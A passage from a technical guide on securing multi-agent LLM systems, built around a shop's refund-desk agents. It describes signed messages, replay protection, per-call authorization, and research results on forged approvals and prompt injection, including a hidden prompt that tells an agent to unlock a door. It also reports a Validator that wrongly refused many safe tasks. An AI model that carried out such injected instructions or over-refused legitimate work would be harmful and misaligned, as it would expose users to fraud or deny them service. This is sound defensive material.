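The database already does part of this, because the row-level policy on the queue stops Intake's login from inserting a row that names Research as its sender. But the policy doesn't cover messages that one agent relays for another, messages sent over the network to another company's agent, or rows that somebody with wider rights alters later. A signature travels with the message and covers all three cases.

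OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2025) gives insecure communication between agents its own category, ASI07. The security company Palo Alto Networks summarises it as a lack of encryption, authentication or "semantic validation" (roughly, checking that the content makes sense), which allows tampering, replay and manipulation of an agent's goals. OWASP writes that spoofed messages have "misdirected entire clusters", but it doesn't name an incident there, though it does for some other categories. *OWASP ASI07* by PointGuard AI, which sells such protection, recommends mutual authentication, signatures, single-use numbers and signed descriptions of agents. None of these would detect a false statement from a genuine sender. Semantic validation might, but it is the vaguest item in the category.

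### The fields of a signed message

Suppose Reviewer approves $60 on order 88213. The software around its model sends Records this message, along with the approval token:

```json
{
  "sender": "reviewer",
  "recipient": "records",
  "task": 5001,
  "action": "approve_refund",
  "arguments": { "order_id": 88213, "amount": 60, "currency": "USD" },
  "nonce": "9f2c61d07a4be358",
  "expires": 1791370500,
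  "signature": "(computed over all the fields above)"
}
```

The model supplies only the action and its arguments, through a tool call. Software fills in everything else, so a hostile email can't make the model name a different sender.

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| sender | determines whose key Records uses to check the signature |
| recipient | prevents delivery of the message to a different agent |
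| task | ties the message to one piece of work, so an approval can't be moved to another |
| action and arguments | describe the request in a form that ordinary code can compare with a rule |
| nonce | a random number that the sender uses only once, which exposes a second copy |
| expires | limits how long the message works, and how long Records must remember its nonce |
| signature | becomes invalid if anyone changes any other field |

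The signature has to cover every field. If it covered only the action and arguments, an attacker could attach Reviewer's signature to a new task with a new nonce, and Records would treat the copy as a fresh approval.

The signed text must also have only one reading. Suppose Reviewer joined the order number and the amount without a separator before signing them. The result, 8821360, could mean $60 on order 88213 or $360 on order 8821, and the signature would be valid for both.

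JSON has separators, but two messages with the same content can differ in field order or spacing, and then a signature made for one doesn't match the other. Programmers usually solve this by converting the message to a fixed form before signing. RFC 8785, for example, sorts the fields and removes the spaces between elements. Alternatively, they can keep the exact text the sender signed and verify it before parsing. That is simpler for a queue, but the shop should store the message in a plain text column, because PostgreSQL's jsonb type discards the original spacing and field order.

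The refund service still relies on the token, not this message. Signed messages are more useful for traffic that has no token, such as Research's findings. They also let Records discard a false task before requesting anything.

### The receiver's checks

Records' software runs these checks in order and stops at the first failure. The model sees the message only if all of them pass.

1. Look up the sender's key in a list that the shop maintains, and verify the signature with it. Ignore any key that arrives inside the message, and accept only the signature algorithm that the list specifies.
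2. Check that the recipient is "records".
3. Check that the message hasn't expired, and that its expiry is no more than an hour away.
4. Check that this sender may request this action. Reviewer may send approve_refund, but Intake and Research may not.
5. Check that the task is still open and the arguments are well formed, which here means one order number and an amount of up to $200.
6. Store the nonce, and reject the message if the same sender has used it before.

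Records checks the signature first because an attacker could have written every other field in an unverified message. It checks the nonce last because, once it stores a nonce, it rejects any later message that uses the same one. If Records stored nonces before it verified signatures, an attacker who had seen Reviewer's nonce could send a forged message with that nonce, and Records would then reject the genuine approval.

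Two copies of a message might also arrive at the same moment. A primary key on the sender and nonce makes the database accept only one of them:

```sql
CREATE TABLE seen_messages (
  sender  text,
  nonce   text,
  expires timestamptz,
  PRIMARY KEY (sender, nonce)
);
GRANT INSERT ON seen_messages TO records;
```

This gives Records one more permission, but Records can't delete or change a stored nonce. A separate job can remove expired nonces. If Records crashes after storing a nonce, its software needs a way to resume that task, because a second delivery of the message will fail. Resuming is safe, since the refund service accepts each refund token only once.

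Under the fourth check, Records should not act when Intake writes, under its own name, that Reviewer has approved a refund, a case that row-level security left open. An approval counts only if it arrives as an approve_refund action with Reviewer's signature. Intake has no legitimate reason to send Records anything, so the software can discard all of Intake's messages to Records.

### A shared secret or a key for each agent

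There are two common ways to compute the signature. The cheaper one is HMAC, the keyed hash that macaroons also use. For a message *m* and a secret *K*, the sender computes

*t* = HMAC(*K*, *m*)

and the receiver computes the same value and compares. Strictly speaking, *t* is an authentication code and not a signature, because the receiver needs *K* too and could have produced *t* itself.

If all four agents share *K*, Intake can write a message that names Reviewer as the sender and compute the same value Reviewer would have computed, so no check can distinguish the two. A correct value therefore shows only that one of the secret's holders produced the message. This stops a channel attacker without the secret, and it also stops an output attacker as long as software fills in the sender. But a key attacker who steals the secret from one agent can send messages as any of the four.

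The other method gives each agent a private key, which only that agent can use, and a matching public key, which anyone may have:

*s* = Sign(private key of Reviewer, *m*)
Verify(public key of Reviewer, *m*, *s*) = true or false

A public key can verify a signature but can't create one. An attacker who steals Intake's private key can sign messages only as Intake. Stealing everything Records holds wouldn't help the attacker imitate Reviewer.

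Developers sometimes settle for giving each pair of agents its own secret. For direct messages, this contains a compromised agent about as well as private keys do. But *n* agents need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 secrets, which is 6 for the refund desk and 190 for a system of twenty agents. Shared secrets also work badly when a third party, such as a token service or an investigator, has to check who wrote a message. For example, a token service that received Reviewer's approval through Records would need the secret that Reviewer and Records share, and it still couldn't tell whether Records had written the approval itself.

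Private keys are somewhat slower to use than a shared secret, but a modern signature still takes far less time than a model's response. The main drawback is having to maintain the list of public keys. An attacker who can edit that list can replace Reviewer's key with their own, so no agent should have write access to it. However, the list lets the shop cut off a compromised Intake by deleting one line, whereas with a shared secret it would have to replace the secret on all the other agents at once.

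### Keeping keys away from the model

A signing key must never be in the model's prompt or memory, or in any file, log or environment variable that the agent's tools can read. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the model's output could get the model to reveal the key.

The safest arrangement is a separate signing program that runs under its own account on the machine, or a key management service that signs messages without releasing the key. The agent's software sends the signer the action and arguments and gets back a signed message. Malicious code in the agent's process can still request signatures while it is running, but it can't copy the key and use it from another computer after the shop has shut the agent down.

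The signing program should also take the sender's name from the account that contacted it, never from the request, and sign only the actions on that agent's list. Intake's signer would then refuse to sign an approve_refund message. The receiver should still make the same check, because an attacker with a stolen key can bypass the signer.

If agents have SPIFFE certificates, the shop could sign messages with their existing private keys, but a separate signing key is usually less trouble. SPIFFE certificates expire quickly, and a row may still be in the queue when its certificate expires, so the shop would have to keep old certificates to verify old rows.

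### Messages in the queue and in shared memory

Encrypted connections protect a message only in transit. Reviewer's approval may then sit in agent_tasks for an hour, where a channel attacker can edit it. The signature therefore has to be stored with the row, and the reader must verify it when reading the row, because a check at insertion can't detect later changes.

Reviewer's signature doesn't cover the status column, because Records has to change the status from "open" to "done", which would invalidate the signature. A channel attacker can therefore set the status back to "open", but the stored nonce prevents a second payment.

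Signatures also don't reveal a missing message. An attacker who can delete rows can remove Reviewer's refusal and leave an earlier approval in place. Numbering each sender's messages makes the gap visible. Bernstein's *Signed A2A message receipts*, the documentation of an open-source project for coordinating agents, describes signed receipts that cover the task, the message's direction, the task's state, a sequence number and a hash of the content.

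Shared memory is harder to protect because agents read the same entry many times, often weeks after it was written. Aikido's summary of the OWASP list includes shared memory among the channels that need authentication. It also describes defences against poisoned memory, including dividing memory into segments, tracking where each entry came from, and letting suspicious entries expire.

Entries that agents are supposed to reread can carry a version number, since a nonce is no use for them. Without the version number, a channel attacker could replace an entry with an older one whose signature is still valid, such as a customer's previous address. The reader has to learn the current version number from somewhere the attacker can't write to.

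An entry's origin matters more than its version. Suppose Intake notes that a customer has passed an identity check, and Research repeats this in a signed report to Reviewer. Research's signature is genuine, but Intake got the claim from an email. If each agent's software attaches the original signed entry, or a hash of it, Reviewer's software can trace the claim back to Intake and refuse to treat it as evidence of identity. Without that link, a claim looks more trustworthy each time an agent repeats it.

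The same rule applies to relayed messages. If Reviewer's decision reaches Records through another agent, Records should verify Reviewer's signature on the original text, because the relaying agent's signature only proves who passed it on.

### Five cases at the refund desk

In the following table, the attacker holds Intake's signing key and can read and alter any row in the queue. Reviewer sometimes signs practice approvals for records-test, the shop's test copy of Records.

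| Case | What reaches Records' software | A private key for each agent | One shared secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged sender | an approval written by Intake that names Reviewer as the sender | rejected: the signature doesn't match Reviewer's key | accepted |
| Altered amount | Reviewer's approval with $60 changed to $160 | rejected: the signature no longer matches | accepted: the attacker signs the new amount |
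| Replay | Reviewer's approval a second time | rejected: Records has already stored the nonce | accepted: the attacker signs a copy with a new task and nonce |
| Wrong recipient | a practice approval meant for records-test | rejected: the recipient is wrong | accepted: the attacker changes the recipient and signs again |
| Genuine signature on a false statement | Reviewer's approval, based on Intake's signed report that a parcel never arrived | accepted | accepted |

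With separate keys, Records rejects the first four even though the attacker has Intake's key, because all four require Reviewer's key. If the attacker also stole Reviewer's key, separate keys would give no more protection than the shared secret.

"Accepted" means only that Records' software passes the message to the model. The refund service still requires a token, so a forged approval would fail there. In the last case, however, Reviewer really did approve the refund, so the token service issues a valid token and the shop pays.

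No change to the message format would fix this, because Intake wrote the report, nobody altered it, and it arrived once at the right agent. The signature is still reliable evidence of who made the false statement, which helps the shop find other approvals that relied on Intake.

### What Agent2Agent signs

Companies that connect their agents to each other often can't choose the message format themselves. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard for such connections. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* for version 1.0 defines a signature for an agent's card but none for its messages.

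An agent card is a public description of an agent, including its web address, its skills and the credentials it requires. A client reads the card before it has any other reason to trust the agent. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), describes two attacks on cards. In one, the attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address. In the other, the attacker puts a prompt injection aimed at the client's model in the card's descriptions.

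Signing a card and checking its signature are both optional. AG2's *Card Signing*, the documentation of a toolkit for building agents, describes them as two separate settings that a developer has to turn on. Ghumare recommends checking signatures above any other security measure. He adds that a valid signature protects the card's integrity but doesn't show whether the organisation behind the key should be given any work. A signature also wouldn't help if a trusted organisation's own card contained an injection.

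The A2A message itself lacks most of what the refund desk's message contains:

| Field | A2A 1.0 message |
|---|---|
| sender | a role, which shows only whether the client or the server sent it |
| recipient | none; the client chooses an address when it connects |
| task | an optional task identifier |
| action and arguments | text, files or structured data, with no fixed list of actions |
| number used once | a required message identifier, but checking for duplicates is optional |
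| expiry | none |
| signature | none |

The specification deliberately treats agents as ordinary business applications and handles identity at the connection level. Live systems must use encryption, the client should verify the server's certificate, and the server must authenticate every request. This is sound for a direct call between two agents, because the receiving server can check who is calling and nobody on the network can alter the message.

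The protection ends when the server accepts the message. If the server puts it in a queue or forwards it to another agent, the next reader has no way to verify who wrote it. In A2A, a client that is itself an agent can pass requests for approval up a chain of agents. The specification warns that credentials passed along the chain are visible to every agent in it, and recommends sending them directly over a separate secure channel.

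Not everyone thinks messages need their own signatures. Tyk's *A2A security*, a guide from a company that sells API management software, advises developers to prevent replay with short-lived sender-bound tokens and a record of used token identifiers, rather than custom message fields. That is good advice for live calls, because standard token libraries are less likely to contain mistakes than a home-made format. But it doesn't protect a stored row, and DPoP, a common method of binding tokens to their sender, leaves the request body unsigned.

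*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), an IETF draft, proposes a standard way for automated clients to sign their web requests so that a server can identify them. It therefore also deals mainly with live requests. Two companies that need signed messages in A2A today can agree to put a signature in the message's metadata, which the protocol leaves open for such uses.

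### An experiment with forged approvals

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tests how far a forged approval gets in a system much like the refund desk. A Supervisor passes each task to a Researcher, which retrieves documents, then to a Validator, which reviews the request, and then to an Executor, which carries it out. Only the Researcher and the Validator run a language model, the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4. The Executor works on a real database containing the headers of 1,000 Enron emails.

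The researchers used 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, covering 13 types of action. They ran each task three times in each condition, which gave 108 safe and 72 unsafe trials per condition. The Executor had two defences: an HMAC-signed token that was valid once and for one task, and a "policy oracle", ordinary software that decides independently whether the requested action is permitted.

They tested two attacks. In the first, which they call memory poisoning, they replaced the Validator with a routine that forged approvals and signed them with the real secret. This attack deceived no model, so it is better understood as the work of an attacker who holds the signing key and has taken over the reviewing agent. In the second, agent hijacking, the Researcher retrieved a document with a fabricated approval, a confidence score and a claim about where the approval came from. The Validator then read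 the Researcher's summary.

The unsafe action rate is the share of unsafe tasks that the Executor carried out. The judgment bypass rate is the share of attacked unsafe tasks in which the attack skipped or defeated the Validator's genuine review.

| Attack | Token and policy | Unsafe action rate | Judgment bypass rate | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged approval | off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
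| Forged approval | on | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Hostile document | off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Hostile document | on | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |

A forged approval led to the execution of every unsafe task without defences and none with them. The bypass rate was 100% by construction, because the routine skipped review by never calling the model. Measuring it separately is still useful, because someone who looked only at the executed actions in the second row would think the system healthy, although an attacker controlled its reviewer.

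The hostile document never got an unsafe task approved, but it led the Validator to refuse about half of the safe tasks. That would be a serious problem for a business and would give attackers an easy way to sabotage it. The difference between 59.3% and 49.1% is probably chance, because the token and the policy can only stop actions after the Validator has approved them, and the 95% interval for 49.1% runs from 28.1% to 70.0%. Safin and colleagues report no blocking rate for clean documents, so the Validator might have refused some of these tasks even without an attack.

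To reduce the false blocking, they added an Observer between the Researcher and the Validator. It is another call to the same model, with instructions to remove claims that somebody has already approved the task or that no further review is needed. It can't approve or block anything. With the defences on, the Observer cut the share of blocked safe tasks from 49.1% to 7.4%.

It also raised the judgment bypass rate from 0% to 4.2%, or 3 of the 72 unsafe trials, though the policy stopped all three. According to the researchers, the Validator had been refusing almost anything with a suspicious claim attached, and it made a few mistakes once it started judging the tasks themselves. The Observer removed the planted claim in 97.2% of trials, but the claim was blatant, and the researchers warn against expecting the same result against an attacker who adapts.

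The refund desk can do something similar without a model. Genuine approvals always arrive in a signed field, so the software can instruct Reviewer to ignore any approval mentioned elsewhere. Recognising such claims in free text would still take a model.

Safin and colleagues then tested each defence alone against the forged approval. The signed token alone gave the same result as no defences, while the policy alone gave the same result as both defences together. They conclude that "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission". They used only one seed, with 60 trials per condition, but the result could hardly have been different because the attacker had the signing secret.

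A private key for each agent wouldn't have helped here either, because the compromised agent was the Validator, whose own key is supposed to sign approvals. Separate keys would matter if the attacker had compromised the Researcher and tried to impersonate the Validator, but the experiment didn't include that case. It also didn't test an attacker without the secret, against whom the token should be most useful, though Safin and colleagues plan to do so. Their results therefore show only that a signature can't contain an agent whose key the attacker holds.

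The policy's perfect score also calls for some caution because, in the main runs, the policy used the same labels that the researchers used to score the results. Those runs therefore showed only that the Executor obeyed its policy. The researchers repeated the attacks with a separate hand-written list of permitted actions and resources, and again no unsafe task got through, but the same group wrote the list, the tasks and the labels.

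The second policy was given only the type of action and the resources involved, and its decisions matched the labels on all 60 tasks, including every unsafe one. That information isn't enough at the refund desk, where a false refund of $60 on order 88213 is the same action on the same resource as a genuine one. A list of permitted actions would allow both. To tell them apart, the policy has to compare the request with facts about the order that neither Intake nor Reviewer can change.

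## Checking each database write outside the model

The refund service is the last program that can stop a false $60 refund on order 88213, and the request's signature and token may both be genuine. So far the service only compares the request with the token, but it can also check the shop's own records about the order.

### Offering a tool and authorizing a call

A developer offers an agent a tool by adding the tool's name, description and argument types to the list given to the model. The list determines what kinds of action the agent can attempt, but not whether the shop should pay $60 on this order. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) calls control over which tools are listed "capability gating" and a check on each call "per-call authorization", and argues that common toolkits provide only capability gating by default.

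A type check verifies the format of a tool call's arguments, not whether the call is authorized. If a tool requires an account number as text, the software rejects a call that omits it but accepts one that contains the attacker's account number, which is also text. If nothing else checks the call, the model's output is both the request and the only evidence that it is legitimate, and the tool becomes a confused deputy.

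Mellafe Zuvic audited the public source code of three toolkits for a check that is on by default, examines the argument values in each call, and refuses the call unless a policy allows it.

| Toolkit | What it restricts by default | What it does with the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | which tools the agent has | usually checks their types, then runs the tool |
| LlamaIndex | which tools the agent has | passes them to the tool |
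| Stripe Agent Toolkit | which actions the agent and its Stripe key may use | forwards the amount, currency, customer and other values |

None of the three had such a check. Developers can add one themselves, and LangChain has an optional component for human approval, so Mellafe Zuvic reports the missing checks as the responsibility of the toolkits' users, not as vulnerabilities. The audit didn't cover Stripe's remote MCP server, which may make further checks.

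### The enforcement point's procedure

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a program that sits between the model and its tools and decides on each call without using a model. Adapted to the refund service, its procedure has five steps:

1. Refuse the call unless the tool's exact name is on the service's own list.
2. Refuse it unless every restricted argument has a permitted value. Here, the order must exist and must be the one in the token.
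3. Refuse it unless the amount is a finite number above zero, no higher than the token's maximum, and no higher than what the customer paid for the order minus any earlier refunds.
4. Refuse it if the single-use key is missing or if the service has seen it before. The token's identifier can serve as this key.
5. Allow the call only if it has passed all four checks. Treat any error along the way as a refusal.

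The second and fourth steps go further than ScopeGate. ScopeGate compares arguments with a fixed set of values, such as a merchant's one verified payout account, but a shop with 400,000 orders needs to look each one up. ScopeGate's published procedure also checks only that a single-use key is present, so another program has to reject any reuse of that key.

The last step means the service makes no refunds while it can't read the orders table. This is inconvenient, but if errors led to approval, an attacker could get a refund by causing one. The service in *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), a study of permissions limited to one task, follows the same rule and refuses a call whenever the separate program that evaluates the policy returns a malformed decision or none at all.

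If two refund requests for the same order arrive together, each check might find no earlier refund. The service should therefore lock the order, run the checks and insert the refund in a single transaction. With PostgreSQL's advisory locks, the service can lock an order without having permission to update orders.

The service must base its checks on records that no agent can influence. For example, it should read the owner of an order from the orders table and ignore any customer named in a message. Mellafe Zuvic applies this rule to a record's whole history, so that no part of the policy may come from a model's output, even indirectly or in advance. At the refund desk, no agent can now write to the orders table, but the Records agent could before the shop cut its permissions. Before relying on rows from that period, the shop should compare them with its payment provider's records.

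ScopeGate can run as a library inside the agent's process, as a separate program beside it, or as a gateway for many agents. Mellafe Zuvic considers these equally secure as long as every call passes through the check. That is true against an output attacker, but a key attacker whose code runs inside the agent's process could bypass the library and use the tool's credentials directly. The refund service avoids this because it runs as a separate process and is the only one allowed to call the stored procedure for refunds.

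### Two calls at the refund desk

Suppose the orders table shows that customer 3107 paid $60 for order 88213 and has had no refund. Records sends the refund service two calls, one for the $60 refund and one for the payout account change that the attacker requested in the original email.

| Check | Refund $60 on order 88213 | Change customer 3107's payout account |
|---|---|---|
| Known tool | on the list | not on the list, so the service refuses |
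| Permitted values | the order exists and matches the token | would fail: the customer has never confirmed this account |
| Amount | $60 of a possible $60 | does not apply |
| Single-use key | new | would fail: no token covers this action |
| Decision | allow | refuse |

The change of account fails at the first check because the agents no longer have a tool for it. If the shop wanted to offer such a tool, the second check would have to compare the new account with those the customer had entered after signing in to the website. An agent could then choose among those accounts but couldn't add a new one, however convincing the email was.

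The refund passes every check whether or not the parcel arrived. To catch a false claim that it didn't, the service needs the reason for the refund, which Reviewer's approval can include, and a record to check it against. If the reason is a missing parcel, the service can query the delivery company's system directly. If the record shows a delivery, the service can refuse the refund and pass the case to a member of staff. Some honest customers will then have to wait, because delivery records are sometimes wrong.

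The attacker can respond by claiming that the item arrived broken. No record can prove or disprove that, so the shop has to rely on overall limits and human approval in such cases.

### Tests of ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic first tested a call much like the second one above. The test used real LangChain tools connected to a simulated merchant, with fixed text in place of a compromised model's output. The call was to replace the merchant's payout account with the attacker's. LangChain's normal procedure made the change, but ScopeGate blocked the identical call because the new account wasn't in the verified set.

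In the next test, none of the 48 hand-written attempts to bypass the checks succeeded. The attempts included invisible characters, lookalike letters, altered tool names, values of the wrong type and missing single-use keys.

The same suite had found a real flaw in an earlier version of ScopeGate, which accepted "not a number" (NaN) as an amount. Software uses NaN for undefined results, such as zero divided by zero, and in most programming languages it is neither greater nor less than any number. A check that only refuses amounts above $60 therefore accepts NaN. ScopeGate now allows only amounts within a set range, such as zero to $60, so it rejects NaN.

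The refund desk could easily have the same flaw, because the numeric type in issue_refund accepts NaN. A single row containing NaN would make every later sum of refunds on that order NaN. PostgreSQL also treats NaN as larger than every number, so the same comparison can give opposite results in the service's code and in the database.

In another test, a model attacked ScopeGate and received the reason for each refusal. Its 40 attempts produced 29 unauthorized calls, nine malformed calls and two legitimate ones. ScopeGate refused all 29 unauthorized calls. Two inexpensive models, GLM-4.5-Air and GPT-4o mini, attempted an unauthorized payout in all ten of their trials when the request looked like a routine finance update. ScopeGate refused every one of these payouts.

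ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls in the main control test. Ten calls are too few to show much about how often it wrongly refuses legitimate ones. A program that refused a quarter of legitimate calls would still allow all ten about 6% of the time.

Mellafe Zuvic says the zeros apply only to these attacks and this budget, and do not prove that no bypass exists. More attempts would mainly serve to find further mistakes like the one with NaN, since the design is a series of comparisons. The tests supplied verified records ready-made, so they did not address the harder problem of whether a real shop's verified records are correct.

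A companion benchmark by the same researcher suggests that a shop shouldn't rely on its model to refuse unauthorized actions. When an injected request looked like part of the user's task, 12 inexpensive models attempted the unauthorized action in 60.3% of cases on average, compared with 18.9% for 15 flagship models. One author wrote all the attack texts, and results varied widely within each group. But a refund desk handling thousands of emails would probably run one of the inexpensive models.

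### Tracking how a request reached a tool

ScopeGate checks each call's arguments, regardless of which agents or documents led to the call. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which also records how information reached the calling agent. SEAgent builds a graph with a node for the user and for each agent, tool call and document database, and adds an arrow for every message or result. Before a tool runs, SEAgent searches the graph for paths that its rules forbid.

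The rules refer to labels that people assign in advance:

| Labelled item | What the labels describe |
|---|---|
| Tool | whether it acts on something local, external or physical |
| | whether it reads, writes or executes |
| | whether its sensitivity is low, moderate or high |
| | whether its output is trusted or unfiltered, and general or personal |
| Agent | whether it is trusted or unfiltered |
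| Document database | whether its contents are trusted or unfiltered, and general or personal |

Each rule specifies a path, a condition on the labels along it, and whether to allow the call, deny it or ask the user. The rule against confused deputies denies any path, of any length, from an unfiltered agent to a tool whose sensitivity is above low. A rule against prompt injection denies paths from unfiltered external content to tools that write or execute something of moderate or high sensitivity.

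Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for confused deputies in multi-agent systems, so they tested that rule on a case study. A user installs a web search agent from an outside developer. The agent's hidden system prompt contains an instruction to ask the user's smart-lock agent to unlock the front door before each search. In AIOS-AutoGen, where agents broadcast messages to each other, the smart-lock agent unlocked the door. With SEAgent running, the call was blocked because the path from the search agent, labeled "unfiltered", to the high-sensitivity unlocking tool matched the rule.

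The researchers wrote the rule for exactly this pattern. The case study shows how SEAgent works, but one scenario can't show how often it would catch a confused deputy in practice. The attack also worked without a malicious agent, when injected text in a search result compromised an honest one. A label based on the agent's origin would miss that case, though the separate rule about external content might catch it.

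SEAgent's benchmark results cover prompt injection and poisoned document databases. On AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of agent tasks and injected instructions, attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent in 39.14% of cases. On InjecAgent, a similar benchmark, they succeeded in 7.19% to 80.00% of cases, depending on the kind of attack. SEAgent reduced the success rate to 0% on both benchmarks.

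A rule that blocks sensitive writes after an agent has read unfiltered text should stop most of these attacks, so the important question is how much honest work it also blocks. Ji and colleagues measured this on a different benchmark, API-Bank, after condensing its conversations into single requests:

| Tools per task | Correct calls, unprotected agent | Correct calls, SEAgent | Honest tasks blocked |
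|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.33% | 74.73% | 0% |
| 2 | 79.27% | 71.34% | 0% |
| 3 or more | 63.43% | 67.91% | 5.13% |

The loss in performance looks small here, but it was larger in a second test with the original conversations and SEAgent's memory component switched on. The overall share of correct calls fell from 72.97% to 68.29%, which the researchers call a modest difference, but in tasks with two tools it fell from 74.39% to 50.00%.

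SEAgent blocked only two legitimate tasks in the first test. In both, the agent had consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would remove the false alarms but reopen a route for attackers, because anyone can edit Wikipedia.

The researchers ran their multi-agent test of SEAgent without labels or rule enforcement because the tools were simulated. The test measured only how SEAgent's other parts affected performance, so it doesn't show how often the rules block legitimate work.

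The rules fit the refund desk badly because every refund starts with a customer's email, which is unfiltered external content, and ends with a sensitive write. The rule against prompt injection would therefore deny every refund, even legitimate ones. The shop could make SEAgent ask a person instead, but then someone would have to approve every refund.

The queue would cause the opposite problem. SEAgent adds a separate node for each tool call, so if Intake writes a message with one call and Records reads it with another, no arrow connects the two nodes. The rules would miss the attack unless the shop made SEAgent record queue entries as messages between agents.

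SEAgent also allows any call that no rule matches, whereas the refund service refuses by default. Allowing unmatched calls makes SEAgent easier to add to a system with many tools, but it leaves open any path its rules don't anticipate. SEAgent depends on correct labels. For some benchmarks, a language model proposed the labels and people corrected them.

Ji and colleagues assume that the tools come from a trusted source and that the attacker can't interfere with the running software. SEAgent therefore protects mainly against an output attacker. It can't block a key attacker who logs in to the database from another computer, because that attacker makes no tool call for it to check.

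### Restricting which data may influence an action

CaMeL and FIDES, two designs from 2025, build similar restrictions into the agent itself. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, the original divides the work between two models. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. The other reads untrusted text but has no tools and can only return values, such as a name or an amount. An interpreter carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks a policy before each tool call. Injected text can change a value but can't add a step to the plan.

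An attacker may only need to change a value that the agent uses. In a test by Ji and colleagues, a homeowner asked a CaMeL agent to give her daughter access to the house, using the ID in a recent message. The message also contained injected text with the attacker's ID, and the agent followed its plan but gave the attacker access. CaMeL's policies are meant to catch such changes, but somebody has to write one that forbids granting access with an ID from an untrusted message.

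*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies CaMeL to systems of several agents, including one that queries an SQL database. If an attacker has put text in the database, that agent can receive it in a query result and pass it to the orchestrator in a report. CaMeL treats the text as untrusted data in both places, so the text can't change either agent's plan.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduces FIDES, which labels data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is. If a tool result would make the conversation less trusted, FIDES puts it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can still inspect the variable's contents in a constrained form. For example, Reviewer could learn which of four standard reasons a customer gave for a refund without reading the rest of the email.

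At the refund desk, either design could stop an email from turning a complaint into a request to change a payout account, but neither could confirm whether a parcel arrived.

The sources disagree about the drawbacks of this protection. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark while keeping task performance comparable. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, object that it makes agents less useful and requires changes to their internal design. They have a competing system, which checks tool calls from outside the agent.

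### Who writes the policy

All these checks depend on a policy, which is hard to write in advance for a general-purpose agent because its permissions have to change with each task. Christodorescu and colleagues add that users often describe their tasks vaguely. If a user tells an assistant to do whatever Alice's latest email asks, the right permissions depend on an email that nobody has read yet.

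The objection is strong against any attempt to list everything an agent may do. It is weaker against general limits, since a company can forbid changes to payout accounts without knowing what its staff will ask for. But general limits can still allow a lot of harm. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a $500 payment limit, which would let an agent pay $499 when the user asked it to pay $100.

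An operator can write a more precise policy for a known job, or software can derive one from each task.

#### Policies written by operators

Mellafe Zuvic insists that operators write the policy, because if a model wrote it, the text that corrupts a call could also corrupt the rule that should stop that call. An operator's rules also stay the same from one task to the next, so an auditor can read and test them.

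Hand-written policies take work to produce and are prone to error. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent partly because its guarantees depend on such error-prone policies. However, Shi and colleagues provide some evidence that human knowledge improves the rules. On ASB, a benchmark of attacks on agents, rules written by a model reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%, while rules that drew on extra human knowledge reduced it to 0%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded against the model-written rules involved tools that closely resembled legitimate ones, and only someone who already knew which tools to trust could tell them apart.

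#### Progent and the widening check

In Progent, a model writes an initial policy from the user's request before the agent has read anything else. The policy is a list of rules about tool names and arguments. Ordinary software checks every call against these rules and blocks any call that matches none of them. After a tool call, the model may propose a new policy that takes the result into account.

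Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that the current policy *P* allows. Progent applies a new policy *P*′ automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

To check this, it uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The solver looks for a call that *P*′ allows and *P* doesn't. If there is one, the change needs approval. The agent's permissions can therefore never grow without approval, even if an attacker fully controls the proposals.

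In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to Slack, so the model proposes a policy change to allow reading emails and posting to Slack. This change requires approval. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model restricts posts to that name, and Progent applies this change automatically. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. The policy doesn't allow sending email, so the attack needs another approval.

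On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, with both the agent and the policy writer running on the outdated GPT-4o. The test was deliberately unfavourable because Progent automatically approved every widening of the policy. The solver's check therefore prevented nothing, and the 1.0% reflects the policy writer's judgment, not the formal guarantee.

The initial policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5%, so most of the benefit came before the policy writer had read any untrusted text. With a human reviewer the rate was 0%, but the researchers assumed the reviewer had strong security awareness and would reject a malicious address. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so reviewers wouldn't face constant requests.

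#### When the policy writer reads untrusted text

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warns that a hostile tool result may lead Progent's update mechanism to loosen its restrictions. The current version of Progent partly addresses this because its solver detects every loosening, but the solver can't determine whether the change is legitimate. In the Slack example, the honest request and the attack both arrive in emails and ask for a new tool. The approver has to tell them apart, often with little more information than the model had.

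Shi and colleagues tried three attacks on the policy writer, including injected text that told it to permit the attacker's tools. With automatic approval on, these raised the success rate only slightly. This result is encouraging, but it is again evidence about how a particular model behaves.

An attacker can also exploit automatic narrowing. Suppose the policy allows Slack messages to anyone, and an attacker controls the result that should contain the user's Slack name. The attacker substitutes their own name, and the model updates the policy to allow messages only to that name. The solver correctly classifies this as a narrowing because the old policy already allowed messages to the attacker, so Progent applies it without approval. The attacker gains no new permission, but the policy now blocks messages to everyone else, including the intended recipient.

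#### PAuth and signed values

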